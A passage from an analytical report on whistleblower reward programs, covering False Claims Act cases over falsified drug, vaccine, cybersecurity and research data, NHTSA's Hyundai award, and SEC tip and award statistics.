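| May 2013 | Ranbaxy pleads guilty and agrees to pay $500 million | 7 years, 9 months |

The FDA kept approving Ranbaxy's products while it investigated the company. Ten days after the conference call with Thakur, the agency announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. Ranbaxy received six new approvals in the nine months after Thakur first contacted the agency. In November 2011 the FDA let the company sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that tens of millions of Americans took. Ranbaxy sold $600 million of it in six months, more than the entire penalty.

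The $500 million consisted of $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million in civil ones, according to the law firm Skadden (2013). The federal government's share of the civil money was $231.8 million, and Thakur received $48.6 million of it, or 21%. Four of the seven criminal counts were for false statements to the FDA. Prosecutors did not charge any executives.

The prospect of a reward did not prompt the original tip. Thakur had been helping the FDA for well over a year before he learned in March 2007 of an organization that finds lawyers for whistleblowers. "I had no idea what a whistleblower was," he told Eban. The reward may have mattered later, since he deepened his involvement once he had a lawyer, but by then the FDA had already inspected the plants and searched the American headquarters. In Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), one of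 his lawyers said that Thakur was the original source behind the government's earlier actions. This supports crediting Thakur with the discovery but does little to show that the False Claims Act led to it.

Many other people also knew about the manipulation, which Thakur called "common knowledge" among senior managers. Kumar and Spreen resigned over it, and Spreen spoke to congressional investigators reluctantly, and only after they subpoenaed her. A reward program known to Ranbaxy's staff would probably have produced a tip before 2005, but we can't confirm that from this case.

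### GlaxoSmithKline's Cidra plant

The other large manufacturing case began at GlaxoSmithKline's plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico. In 2002, after the FDA issued a warning letter about the plant, the company sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager, to help fix the problems. She found contaminated products and packages with the wrong pills, and she urged her superiors to stop shipments. The company let her go in 2003. She took her findings to the FDA and filed a qui tam suit in 2004.

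In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $750 million, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs. Eckard received about $96 million, roughly 22% of the federal share of the civil settlement. The settlement came more than six years after she sued.

The Cidra case is weaker evidence about false records than the Ranbaxy case, because the FDA already knew that the plant had problems and the guilty plea was about bad drugs rather than forged data. It does show that someone in quality control can bring a highly technical suit and win. The evidence included physical products that a laboratory could test, which probably helped.

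### When a lie to a regulator becomes a false claim

In both cases, the connection to public money was fairly simple because Medicaid and other programs had paid for pills that did not meet their specifications. But Ranbaxy's invented Brazilian data cost the United States nothing, so no whistleblower could have sued under the Act over those files alone.

The connection between false data and government payments is harder to prove when the drug seems to work and only the evidence for it is false. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, but other agencies decide whether to pay for it. So the whistleblower must show that the false data affected the FDA's approval, and that the payments depended on that approval. The company can argue that the FDA would have approved the drug anyway, or that the other agency would have paid for it even if it had known the truth.

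The leading case on materiality is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2016. A Massachusetts mental health clinic had billed Medicaid for treatment by staff who lacked the required licenses or supervision. A teenage patient died after a reaction to a drug that one of them had prescribed, and her parents sued. The Court held that the bills could be false even though they contained no explicit lie, because they described the treatment but omitted facts needed to keep the description from being misleading. But the Court also called the test for materiality "demanding." Courts must look at how officials actually behave, and it isn't enough that the government labeled compliance with a regulation a condition of payment. The Court said that if the government pays a claim in full when it actually knows about the violation, that is very strong evidence that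 the violation was not material.

Under this rule, the engineer at the invented infusion pump company has a weaker case if the veterans' hospitals learn about the missing safety tests and keep paying. The company will say this shows the tests did not matter. The engineer can reply that the hospitals did not know whether her allegation was true, or that they had patients who needed pumps and no other supplier. Both replies are reasonable, and *Escobar* allows them because it treats continued payment as evidence rather than an automatic defense. According to ArentFox Schiff, two of the judges in the Janssen appeal raised this distinction when they asked whether Janssen wanted to turn one factor into a legal rule.

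Soon after *Escobar*, two appeals courts disagreed about how to treat a company that had deceived one agency in order to be paid by another, a situation *Escobar* did not involve.

In *D'Agostino v. ev3*, also from 2016, a former sales representative accused a device maker of misleading the FDA to win approval for Onyx, a liquid that surgeons use to block abnormal blood vessels in the brain. He said that the company had misrepresented how it would market the device and train surgeons. The First Circuit ruled against him because the FDA had known of his accusations for six years and had not recalled or relabeled Onyx. The court reasoned that without official action by the FDA, he could not show that the alleged lies had caused the approval, and therefore the government's payments. The judges worried that a jury could otherwise overrule the FDA, because if every sale of an approved device were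 a false claim carrying triple damages, the maker would have to stop selling it even if the agency's experts wanted it on the market.

The Ninth Circuit took a different view the next year in *Campie v. Gilead*. Two former employees alleged that Gilead had bought an ingredient for its HIV drugs from an unapproved factory in China, and had later hidden bad test results to get the factory approved. Gilead pointed out that the FDA had never withdrawn its approval of the drugs, but the court did not treat that as decisive. It said that an agency can have many reasons for leaving a drug on the market, and that a company should not be able to use an approval it got by fraud to defend itself against a fraud suit. Gilead had also stopped using the factory, so later payments for its drugs were weak evidence of what officials would have done earlier.

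Gilead asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government told the justices that it would seek dismissal if the suit went back to the trial court, partly because of the burden of producing documents. The Supreme Court declined in January 2019. Although the Campies had won the argument about the law, a trial judge dismissed the suit later that year at the government's request, before any trial on the facts.

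The First Circuit's concern is serious, because jurors are poor judges of whether a brain implant should stay on the market. But its rule assumes that the FDA would act if it believed the accusations, and the Ranbaxy record contradicts this. By the spring of 2006 the FDA considered Thakur credible and had confirmed serious problems at the plant, yet it was still approving Ranbaxy's drugs. An official told Thakur that the agency was under heavy pressure to approve one of them. A company in Ranbaxy's position could have cited every approval as proof that the FDA didn't care. By late 2008, after the import ban, Thakur could probably have satisfied even the First Circuit. The rule therefore makes a relator's case depend on whether the regulator eventually admits it was deceived.

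### Two suits over vaccine data

Stephen Krahling and Joan Wlochowski worked as virologists at Merck, testing blood samples for a trial of its mumps vaccine. They alleged that the laboratory had added animal antibodies to the samples and changed results by hand to make the vaccine appear at least 95% effective. Merck denied the accusation. Krahling called the FDA in 2001, and an inspector who visited the laboratory criticized it for changing raw data without justification. Krahling and Wlochowski sued Merck in 2010, and the government declined to join.

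The whistleblowers had worked on the disputed tests themselves, so they were the kind of insiders a regulator would most want to hear from. They lost on materiality because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which buys vaccines for children, kept buying and recommending Merck's vaccine after it learned of the accusations. A trial judge ruled for Merck in 2023 and the Third Circuit agreed in 2024, so after 14 years of litigation no jury had considered whether the data were false.

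The CDC's behavior is good evidence that it would have bought the vaccine anyway. Until 2022 Merck made the only mumps vaccines licensed in the United States, so the alternative was to leave children unprotected. Officials could have cared a great deal about the vaccine's true effectiveness and still have bought it, so the CDC's behavior is poor evidence that the data were unimportant. The test in *Escobar* is whether a false statement could change the decision to pay, and very few statements could when there is only one supplier.

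Brook Jackson's suit over the COVID-19 vaccine trial had a different weakness. Willett, writing for the Fifth Circuit, recounts that Jackson joined Ventavia, the contractor that ran three of the trial's sites, in September 2020. She told her supervisors about violations of the trial's rules and recommended pausing enrollment. She then reported her concerns to the FDA. Ventavia fired her the same day and resumed enrollment the next day.

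Jackson's first attempt to connect the violations to a payment failed. Pfizer had agreed to deliver 100 million doses of a vaccine that the FDA had approved or authorized. In 2023 the trial judge reasoned that the government had conditioned payment on that authorization, not on whether each test site followed the rules. She then alleged instead that false data had misled the FDA into authorizing the vaccine, and that the government bought the doses because of the authorization.

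That is the right form for such a claim, but the facts made it hard to prove. Ventavia had enrolled about 1,000 of the trial's roughly 44,000 participants, and the FDA could have excluded all of their results with little effect on the overall finding. The government had the suit dismissed before any court decided the point, so the case does not settle how courts should treat false trial data.

Jackson also lost her claim that Ventavia had retaliated against her. She had to show that she was trying to stop fraud on the government and that Ventavia knew it. *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld* (Reiss, 2026) explains that she failed on both counts. Her complaints at work were about breaches of the trial's protocol and FDA rules, not about false bills. An employee who reports a falsified record to a supervisor may therefore have no protection under the Act unless she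 also links it to government money, which few laboratory workers would think to do.

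## Have rewards exposed false technical reports outside the drug industry?

Rewards have helped expose false technical reports by defense contractors, carmakers and research institutes, though few cases are known. The awards ranged from $201,250, shared by two people, to $33.75 million. At Duke University and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, the false data had become known before anyone sued for a reward, so the reward mostly paid for turning a known problem into a legal case.

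Most of these false reports went to the agency that was paying for the work. They were easier to punish than the drug companies' lies to the FDA because nobody had to show that one agency's mistake had caused another to pay.

### MORSECORP's cybersecurity score

MORSECORP, a private company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, works for the Army and the Air Force. Its contracts required it to protect sensitive defense information with the security controls in a standard called NIST SP 800-171. Since November 2020, defense contractors have had to post a score for how well they meet this standard in a Defense Department database. The scores run from −203 to 110.

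On January 21, 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In May 2022 it hired a cybersecurity consultant to look for gaps, and on July 27 the consultant told the company that its score was −142. Only about 22% of the controls were fully in place. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database until June 15, 2023, when it submitted a new score of 57 from an outside assessment. The company admitted these facts in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025).

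The relator was Kevin Berich, the company's head of security. He joined in January 2021, the month of the false score, and still worked there when he sued, according to *Whistleblower settlement puts defense contractors on high alert* (2025). He filed suit on January 19, 2023, about six months after the consultant's warning. The government served MORSECORP with a subpoena 49 days later, and the company corrected its score 14 weeks after that.

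MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million plus interest. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* reports that Berich's share was 18.5%, or $851,000. The company also paid $198,616 toward his legal costs. The $4.6 million was twice the $2.3 million in restitution it included, whereas a trial could have brought triple damages.

MORSECORP did not admit that anyone knew in January 2021 that its score of 104 was wrong. Whoever calculated it may have been dishonest, graded generously or misread the standard. The company could no longer blame generous grading or a misreading after July 2022, when it received a score 246 points lower on the same scale. Berich didn't need to prove what the right score was, because his employer had paid a consultant to calculate it. The consultant had the same evidence as Berich, but it was working for MORSECORP.

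The company might eventually have corrected the score on its own. It was evidently fixing its systems, since outside assessors gave it 82 in October 2023 and 110 in May 2024. Managers may have planned to update the database once they had a respectable score. If so, Berich's suit brought the correction forward by months, but without him the Defense Department might never have learned that the company's true score was −142 while the department was paying it.

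### Two more cybersecurity scores

Georgia Tech reported a cybersecurity score of 98 for its whole campus in December 2020. Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, former senior members of its cybersecurity compliance team, sued in 2022. According to the government's complaint, described in the Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*, the campus had no single computer system to score. The score was allegedly for a "fictitious" environment that held no defense information. A laboratory doing cyber-defense research for the military also had no antivirus software until December 2021, allegedly because the professor in charge did not want it.

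In this case, the evidence against the score was that what it described did not exist. The compliance staff knew how the campus network was built. A Defense Department official who saw only the score could not have known this, although she could have asked which computers it covered.

The university's contracting affiliate settled for $875,000 in September 2025, after three years of litigation and without a finding of liability. Craig and Koza together received $201,250, or 23% of the settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. That is about $100,000 each if they split it evenly.

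LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). In 2024 a government assessment center checked the company's systems and scored them at −170. The gap was even larger than MORSECORP's, yet the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* mentions no whistleblower. Regulators can evidently catch a false score without an insider if they can send their own assessors to repeat the measurement. However, the assessment came about three years after LOGZONE's alleged failures began in May 2021.

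These cases are a tiny part of False Claims Act enforcement. HaystackID's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*, an article by an electronic-evidence company, counts nine cybersecurity settlements worth over $52 million in fiscal 2025. That is less than 1% of the year's $6.89 billion False Claims Act total, and some of the nine cases were not about scores. In one, a genomics company had sold agencies vulnerable software. The largest settlements did not involve the most extreme scores. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a defense contractor and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million in May 2025 to settle another whistleblower's allegations.

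### Hyundai and Kia's recall reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, requires carmakers to report a safety defect within five working days of when they knew, or should have known, of it. The report must describe the defect and the vehicles affected. NHTSA relies heavily on these reports because carmakers have the warranty claims, broken parts and engineers.

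On September 10, 2015, Hyundai reported a defect in its Theta II engine and recalled Sonatas from the 2011 and 2012 model years. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Hyundai said that machining at its Alabama factory could leave metal debris in the engine, which could wear out a bearing and make the car stall. The company said it had not considered this a safety problem, because the noise and dashboard lights gave drivers plenty of warning. In March 2017, Hyundai recalled later Sonatas and some Santa Fe Sports, and its sister company Kia recalled cars with similar engines.

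Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, had evidence that Hyundai and Kia were hiding a design flaw that made engines seize and catch fire, according to his lawyers in Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021). He raised his concerns at work without success. In August 2016 he took documents to NHTSA's office, and he kept helping the agency for several years.

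NHTSA already knew that the engines stalled and had raised the problem with Hyundai in June 2015. Drivers whose cars had stalled on the highway could also have confirmed it. But NHTSA didn't know how much the companies knew, or when. Kim's documents included material from a quality team at the Korean parent company, and he explained the team's role in recall decisions. Only someone inside the company could have supplied this. A false statement about what a company knew is harder for outsiders to check than a false statement about an engine, because testing the engine can't show what the company knew.

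NHTSA opened two investigations in May 2017. In November 2020 the companies accepted penalties of $210 million for recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and giving NHTSA inaccurate information about the defects. Hyundai disputed the agency's claims but settled, so no court ruled on them.

NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination* calls Kim's information a "primary impetus" for the investigations and concludes that the agency probably wouldn't have learned some of it without him. Officials were justifying the largest award the law allows, so they had some reason to stress his importance, but no obvious reason to understate what they already knew. The determination is stronger evidence of detection than a qui tam settlement announcement, which usually doesn't discuss what the government would have found alone.

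The award was $24.3 million, or 30% of the money collected. The penalties were much larger than the money collected:

| Part of the $210 million | Amount | Counted toward the award? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid to the government | $81 million | Yes |
| Money the companies had to spend on safety projects, such as a test laboratory | $56 million | Only if they failed to spend it and had to pay it instead |
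| Suspended penalties, due only after further violations | $73 million | Undecided unless collected |

Kim asked for 30% of the amounts in the first two rows, or $41.1 million. NHTSA refused because the law limits awards to a share of the money collected. The agency's reading of the law seems right, but it means that a whistleblower's award shrinks when officials accept a new test laboratory instead of cash.

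Under the car safety program, NHTSA could penalize a late or inaccurate report directly, so Kim never had to connect the report to a government purchase, which was the biggest difficulty in the drug cases. However, the program is open to fewer people, since only employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can claim an award.

The program has also produced very little. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* still listed only Kim's award. Congress authorized the awards in 2015, but the formal rule for the program did not take effect until January 16, 2025. When Kim visited the agency, it had never paid a whistleblower and had no rules for doing so, so a reward must have looked uncertain.

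### Duke's mouse data

Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle claims that it had used falsified data in grant applications and progress reports. The Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million* lists 30 grants between 2006 and 2018 from the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research.

The data came from Erin Potts-Kant, a technician who measured how well mice could breathe. The federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) found that she changed data from the measuring equipment or made up whole datasets. She passed the results to scientists, who put them in their papers. ORI found false data in 39 published papers, and Potts-Kant admitted misconduct.

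An altered lung measurement looks like any other, so to prove the falsification, an investigator needed the equipment's original output or had to find that none existed. Duke's laboratory also ran experiments for other research groups, so a scientist could put her name on a paper without seeing the underlying data files.

According to Business North Carolina, Joseph Thomas, a Duke biologist, worked in the same laboratory as Potts-Kant and thought her results were "too good," with unusually few errors. Thomas's *Amended Complaint* (2015) instead places him in a neighboring laboratory of the same division from February 2012. Either way, he was close enough to judge her work and to hear what colleagues said about it.

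But Duke discovered the misconduct in 2013 after it fired Potts-Kant for unrelated embezzlement, according to Government Executive (2019), so Thomas's suspicions didn't start the university's inquiry. Thomas's complaint alleges that Duke had ignored earlier warnings about her data. Judging by the grants in the settlement, the false data had been circulating for about seven years by 2013.

In his 2013 suit, Thomas alleged that Duke was hiding the extent of the problem from the government and still submitting false data. If that is true, he exposed Duke's cover-up rather than the original falsification. Duke settled without a finding of liability, so the allegation remains unproven.

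The case took six years. It stayed secret until 2016, and a judge refused to dismiss it in April 2017, according to Retraction Watch's *$200M research misconduct case against Duke moving forward* (2017). The government declined to join the suit, so Thomas pursued it himself. He received $33.75 million, the full 30%, which is very unusual for a suit the government declines to join.

### Dana-Farber's published images

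Sholto David, who looks for signs of manipulation in published scientific papers, never worked at Dana-Farber, a cancer institute in Boston. He came to its papers in late 2023 by following the coauthors of a researcher at another hospital. In January 2024 he published a blog post about suspicious images in dozens of papers, and the institute soon asked journals to retract six of them and correct many more. He sued Dana-Farber in April with a complaint that covered 95 studies. Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) describes the case.

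Dana-Farber agreed in December 2025 to pay $15 million to settle fraud allegations. It admitted that researchers had used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some papers used the same image to represent different experiments or different mice. Others contained images that had been rotated, magnified or stretched. Another researcher won four NIH grants with applications that discussed one of his papers without disclosing that some of its images were wrong. David, the whistleblower, received $2,625,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*.

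The evidence was available to anyone with access to the papers. One of the grant applications relied on a 2015 article that was not corrected until 2024. Scientists had already questioned some of the institute's images on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. David contributed to the legal case by gathering the examples and linking the papers to particular grants. One of his lawyers, Eugenie Reich, said that people who find bad papers are "not always seeing the money behind the patterns."

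David published his findings three months before he sued and had never been involved in a False Claims Act case, so the prospect of an award doesn't explain how the images were exposed, though it may explain why the government recovered $15 million. His share was 17.5%, well above the 10% limit for suits based mainly on hearings, official reports or news stories, so other outsiders who work from published papers have reason to file similar suits.

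The Dana-Farber case is weaker evidence about deliberate lying than the Duke case. The institute admitted that a senior researcher had supervised his staff poorly, but not that he had forged anything, and Reich described the problem in his papers as flawed data rather than misconduct. However, images had been rotated and stretched, which is hard to do by accident.

David's method works only when a false record itself contains evidence that it is false. He can compare a copied image with the original if both are published. If the researchers had altered numbers in a spreadsheet, as Potts-Kant did, he would probably have found nothing.

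### What the exposed records had in common

| Case | What the record said | What contradicted it | Who could see that evidence | Time until a report or inspection reached the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | Security score of 104 | A consultant's score of −142 | Managers, security staff, the consultant | 2 years |
| Georgia Tech (alleged) | Campus-wide score of 98 | No campus-wide system existed | Cybersecurity staff | Under 2 years |
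| LOGZONE (no whistleblower named) | Security score of 110 | A government score of −170 | Staff, and inspectors once they visited | About 3 years |
| Hyundai and Kia | Causes, scope and timing of an engine defect | Internal quality files | Staff at the Korean parent company | 11 months |
| Duke | Lung measurements in mice | Original equipment data, or its absence | People with access to the laboratory's files | About 7 years |
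| Dana-Farber | Images from separate experiments | The same images elsewhere in print | Any careful reader | Up to 10 years |

(The last column starts with the earliest false record or alleged violation in each case. For Hyundai and Kia it starts with the first recall report, although NHTSA believed that the companies had known about the defect earlier.)

In these six cases, the most visible evidence took the longest to reach the government. Thousands of scientists could have checked Dana-Farber's images, but nobody had that job. Berich, Craig and Koza were responsible for the systems their employers had misdescribed, and they sued within two years. Access to evidence isn't enough if nobody has a reason to examine it, although six cases can't establish a rule.

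In each successful whistleblower case, somebody could check the false statement against a document, a dataset or a plain fact about the organization, and no whistleblower had to repeat the original measurement. Without the consultant's report, for example, Berich would have had to argue about each of MORSECORP's security controls separately. A cautious company could therefore protect itself by never commissioning an honest assessment. A second record to check against will matter just as much for training compute.

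Money was also within reach, through a contract, a grant or a penalty for false reporting, and the organizations could afford to pay.

These conditions come from successful cases, and failed ones rarely become public in the same detail. The Justice Department announces settlements but not every suit it declines, and NHTSA's public list shows the award it granted but not the unsuccessful tips. Many security chiefs with evidence as good as Berich's may have brought cases that failed.

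Courts did publicly explain one failure, the mumps vaccine suit against Merck. The suit met most of these conditions, but the whistleblowers lost because the government kept buying the vaccine.

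## What do tips and awards at the SEC show?

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025 and awarded over $60 million to 48 people. The published figures don't measure how much fraud the program uncovers. Two people sent over 40% of the tips, the awards mostly went to people who had come forward in earlier years, and the SEC publishes no regular count of the cases that began with a whistleblower. About 11% of the tips concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category closest to false regulatory records.

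### The tips, with and without two people

The SEC attributes about 12,000 of the 2025 tips to two people, an average of about 16 tips per person per day. The same two people sent over 14,000 tips in 2024 and nearly 7,000 in 2023, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The 2023 award figures in the table below come from Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026).

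| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two people | From everyone else | Awards | People awarded | Awards per remaining tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | almost 7,000 | about 11,400 | $600 million | 68 | $53,000 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 | $255 million | 47 | $23,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | $60 million | 48 | $4,000 |

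The total number of tips rose 36% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Without the two bulk submitters, it fell by about 3% in 2024 and rose by about 37% in 2025, so the surge in tips from everyone else came a year later than the surge in the total.

Rewards probably weren't the main cause of the 2025 surge in whistleblower tips, because reports from outside the whistleblower program also rose. The SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that year, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to Orrick (2026). Subtracting the whistleblower tips leaves about 26,800 other reports, up by roughly a third from about 20,200.

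In 2025, most whistleblowers complained about market manipulation (28%) or offering fraud (27%), which means selling investments with false promises. Another 11% complained about corporate disclosures and financials. If that share applies to all 27,000 tips, it comes to about 3,000, but this is only a rough guide to how many people reported false records. Whistleblowers choose the category themselves, and the corporate disclosures category includes misleading press releases as well as forged ledgers. Offering fraud can also involve forged documents. The bulk submitters distort the percentages too. In 2024, when they sent more than half of the tips, manipulation accounted for 37% and corporate disclosures for 8%.

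### Why awards per tip are misleading

Each year's awards are for tips sent much earlier, so the fall of more than 90% in awards per remaining tip over two years doesn't mean that a tip sent in 2025 was worth less than a tenth of one sent in 2023. The SEC has to investigate, bring a case and win or settle it before anyone can claim an award. Fraud cases alone often take two years or more to produce results, according to the SEC (2026). The whistleblower then files a claim, and officials make a preliminary decision that she can ask them to reconsider. Hardly anyone who sent a tip in 2025 could have received an award by the end of that year.

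Payment can take even longer. The SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million in fiscal 2025, almost three times what it awarded them that year, because it was still paying awards from earlier years.

A better measure would follow all the tips from one year until the last case closed and count how many led to sanctions. The SEC's annual reports don't do this, but they do show that success is rare. The agency made about one award for every 300 remaining tips in 2025 and one for every 170 in 2023.

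The SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people from 2011 to 2024, and awards in the two years since bring the totals to more than $2.4 billion and 557 people. (The SEC counts a person twice if they win awards in two separate orders.) The average is about $4.3 million, but a few very large awards pull it up. In 2024, two whistleblowers in one case shared about $98 million, 38% of the year's total. The one whose tip started the investigation received about $82 million, and the other, who came later and helped with one part of the case, received about $16 million.

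### Refusals and the 2026 awards

The SEC refused awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025, almost six times as many as it paid. It granted awards in about 16% of its award decisions that year, down from about 35% in 2024, according to *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026).

Many of the people the SEC refused awards may never have helped with a case. Anyone can claim an award in a covered action, even if investigators never saw or used their tip. The SEC's stated reasons for refusing claims include that the tip was never seen or used, that it was not voluntary, or that it was not original. The SEC barred five people from the program in 2025 for repeatedly filing frivolous claims. It also issued 198 preliminary refusals through a shortened process for straightforward cases.

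Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, now represents whistleblowers at a private law firm. In Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), he took the refusals as a sign that the agency was clearing a backlog, and he expected payouts to rise. The agency's figures give his view some support, since its staff made 82 preliminary recommendations to grant awards during 2025, while 48 people received one.

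The SEC refused all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, from October to December 2025. This was only the second time since 2016 that the agency had granted no awards in the first quarter of a fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. A year earlier, it had awarded over $15.8 million in the same months. The federal government was shut down for 43 days of the 2026 quarter, which may explain some of the drop, although the SEC still issued refusals.

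By August 2026 the agency had awarded $88 million to 27 people. The mean award was about $3.3 million, more than twice the 2025 average of $1.25 million, so Wang's report that the average award had reached a historic low is wrong for the mean. The typical award was small, however, because three people received almost 90% of the money, while 14 received less than $500,000 each.

Over the full year, the SEC made 65 awards worth over $158 million, so well over half of the awards came in the last two months. The average award was about $2.4 million, roughly double the 2025 average but less than half the 2024 average. Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still thinks the SEC has become stingier.

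Stephen Kohn, chairman of the advocacy group National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that large awards are the key to persuading senior executives to come forward. That is plausible, since executives have the most to lose. But the average award can fall without the SEC becoming less generous, because smaller cases produce smaller awards even at the same percentage. The SEC normally removes the percentage from its published award orders to protect the whistleblower's identity, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the percentages or the sizes of the cases have changed.

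Future awards may well be smaller, whatever the agency's attitude. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 583 two years earlier, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). It obtained orders for $1.095 billion, or $860 million after subtracting amounts that defendants had satisfied in cases outside the SEC. Even if whistleblowers had contributed to every one of those cases, the SEC collected all the money, and everyone got the maximum percentage, the awards would be

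30% × $860 million = $258 million.

That is less than half of what the SEC awarded in 2023. (Whistleblowers can also earn a share of related cases that other agencies bring, so the true ceiling is somewhat higher.)

### How much SEC enforcement starts with a whistleblower?

The SEC publishes no official series showing what share of its investigations began with a whistleblower's tip or what share of its enforcement actions used one, so nobody outside the agency knows either figure.

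The way the SEC handles tips helps explain the gap. The Office of Market Intelligence, which is separate from the whistleblower office, sorts all incoming tips. The whistleblower office usually looks into what a tip contributed only after someone has claimed an award in a covered action. Its lawyers then ask the investigators for sworn accounts of how they used the information. This produces good evidence about the people who claim awards, but none about the SEC's other cases.

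Of the 47 people who received awards in 2024, 27 (57%) had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 had contributed significantly to one that was already open. The 57% does not measure the share of all SEC investigations that whistleblowers start, because it covers only people whose tips helped win a large case and leaves out every case the agency built without a whistleblower.

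A rough estimate is possible from the number of cases. The SEC granted awards in 31 covered actions in fiscal 2025 and brought 303 standalone enforcement actions that year. (The standalone count leaves out proceedings that merely follow from an earlier conviction or court order.) The ratio is

31 ÷ 303 = 10%.

This ratio is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the awards were for cases from earlier years. If the SEC was bringing more cases then, as it was in 2024, the ratio is too high. But the awards exclude cases with sanctions of $1 million or less, whistleblowers who didn't claim in time, and compliance staff whose jobs disqualified them. Those omissions make the ratio too low, and they could easily be the larger error.

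The SEC had awarded whistleblowers $2.2 billion by the end of fiscal 2024. Awards are 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected, so whistleblowers contributed to cases that brought in between $7.3 billion and $22 billion. The SEC would have collected some of that money without them, especially in investigations that were already open.

Even a complete official count would have to decide how to classify some ambiguous cases. In 2024 the SEC awarded more than $37 million to a whistleblower who had complained persistently inside the company. The complaints led the company to investigate and report itself to the SEC, which then opened its own investigation. A count based on who first told the SEC could record this as self-reporting, although the company might never have come forward without the employee.

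The SEC Office of Inspector General could produce better figures, but its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, lists no completed or ongoing audit of the whistleblower program. One ongoing evaluation matters to whistleblowers because it examines how well the SEC collects overdue penalties and repayments.

The 2024 report contains better evidence about who supplies useful information. About 62% of award recipients were insiders, and the rest were outsiders, who can include investors and competitors. Thirty-seven of the 47 awards rested on firsthand knowledge, four on the kind of analysis anyone could do with public information, and six on both. Outsiders and insiders sometimes contributed to the same case. In one, two whistleblowers submitted an analysis that led the SEC to open an investigation. A third person, who had firsthand knowledge, then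 told investigators about another problem, which increased the sanctions.

### Monsanto's rebates

Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, agreed in February 2016 to pay an $80 million penalty for misstating its earnings over three years. The case shows that a company can file false financial records even when the sales in them are real.

Cheaper generic competitors had been taking Roundup's customers. In 2009 Monsanto's sales staff encouraged distributors to buy more before the company's financial year ended, and promised them rebates the following year. Monsanto counted the sales in 2009 but left much of the cost of the rebates until 2010. Suppose a distributor bought $10 million of Roundup in exchange for a promised rebate of $1 million. Monsanto would have earned $9 million from the sale, but its 2009 accounts would show $10 million, and the rebate would reduce its 2010 profits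 instead.

An outsider who checked the shipments and payments would have found them genuine. The accounts were false because of a promise that sales and finance staff knew about but investors did not. An insider could prove the record false by pointing to contradictory evidence inside the company, as with the consultant's report at MORSECORP.

In August 2016 the SEC announced an award of more than $22 million to a company insider without naming the case. The whistleblower's lawyer said it was the Monsanto case and described the client as a former finance executive there. The award was more than a quarter of Monsanto's penalty. The SEC said it would have been extremely difficult to discover the wrongdoing without this person. The agency was promoting its program, but the claim is believable because the evidence was a set of promises about future payments.

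Monsanto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The insider helped the SEC punish the false accounts, but the penalty came more than six years after the first rebate promises, long after investors had relied on those accounts.

### Do private lawyers decide which tips succeed?

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argues in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) that private lawyers have too much influence over the program. The SEC can't investigate every tip, so it benefits from lawyers who pick out promising ones and present them well. Those lawyers choose their clients in private and answer to no public body for their choices. Platt obtained SEC records under the Freedom of Information Act and found that a disproportionate share of the award money went to clients of lawyers who bring many tips, and that some of these lawyers used to work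 at the agency.

McKessy's career is an example of this movement between the agency and private practice, though it doesn't show favoritism. A former official knows what investigators need and can help a client supply it. But an insider who can't get such a lawyer may have a worse chance of being heard, even with equally good evidence.

Defenders of the lawyers can argue that they screen tips for the SEC. Two people sent the agency about 33,000 tips in three years. A lawyer who is paid only if the client wins has a strong reason to turn such people away, and investigators can reasonably give more attention to a tip that an experienced lawyer has already checked. Experienced lawyers may also win more often because they attract the best cases. Engstrom's study of False Claims Act suits found that the Justice Department was more likely to join suits from experienced lawyers, but it also left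 the reason unresolved. A whistleblower needs a lawyer only if she wants to stay anonymous.

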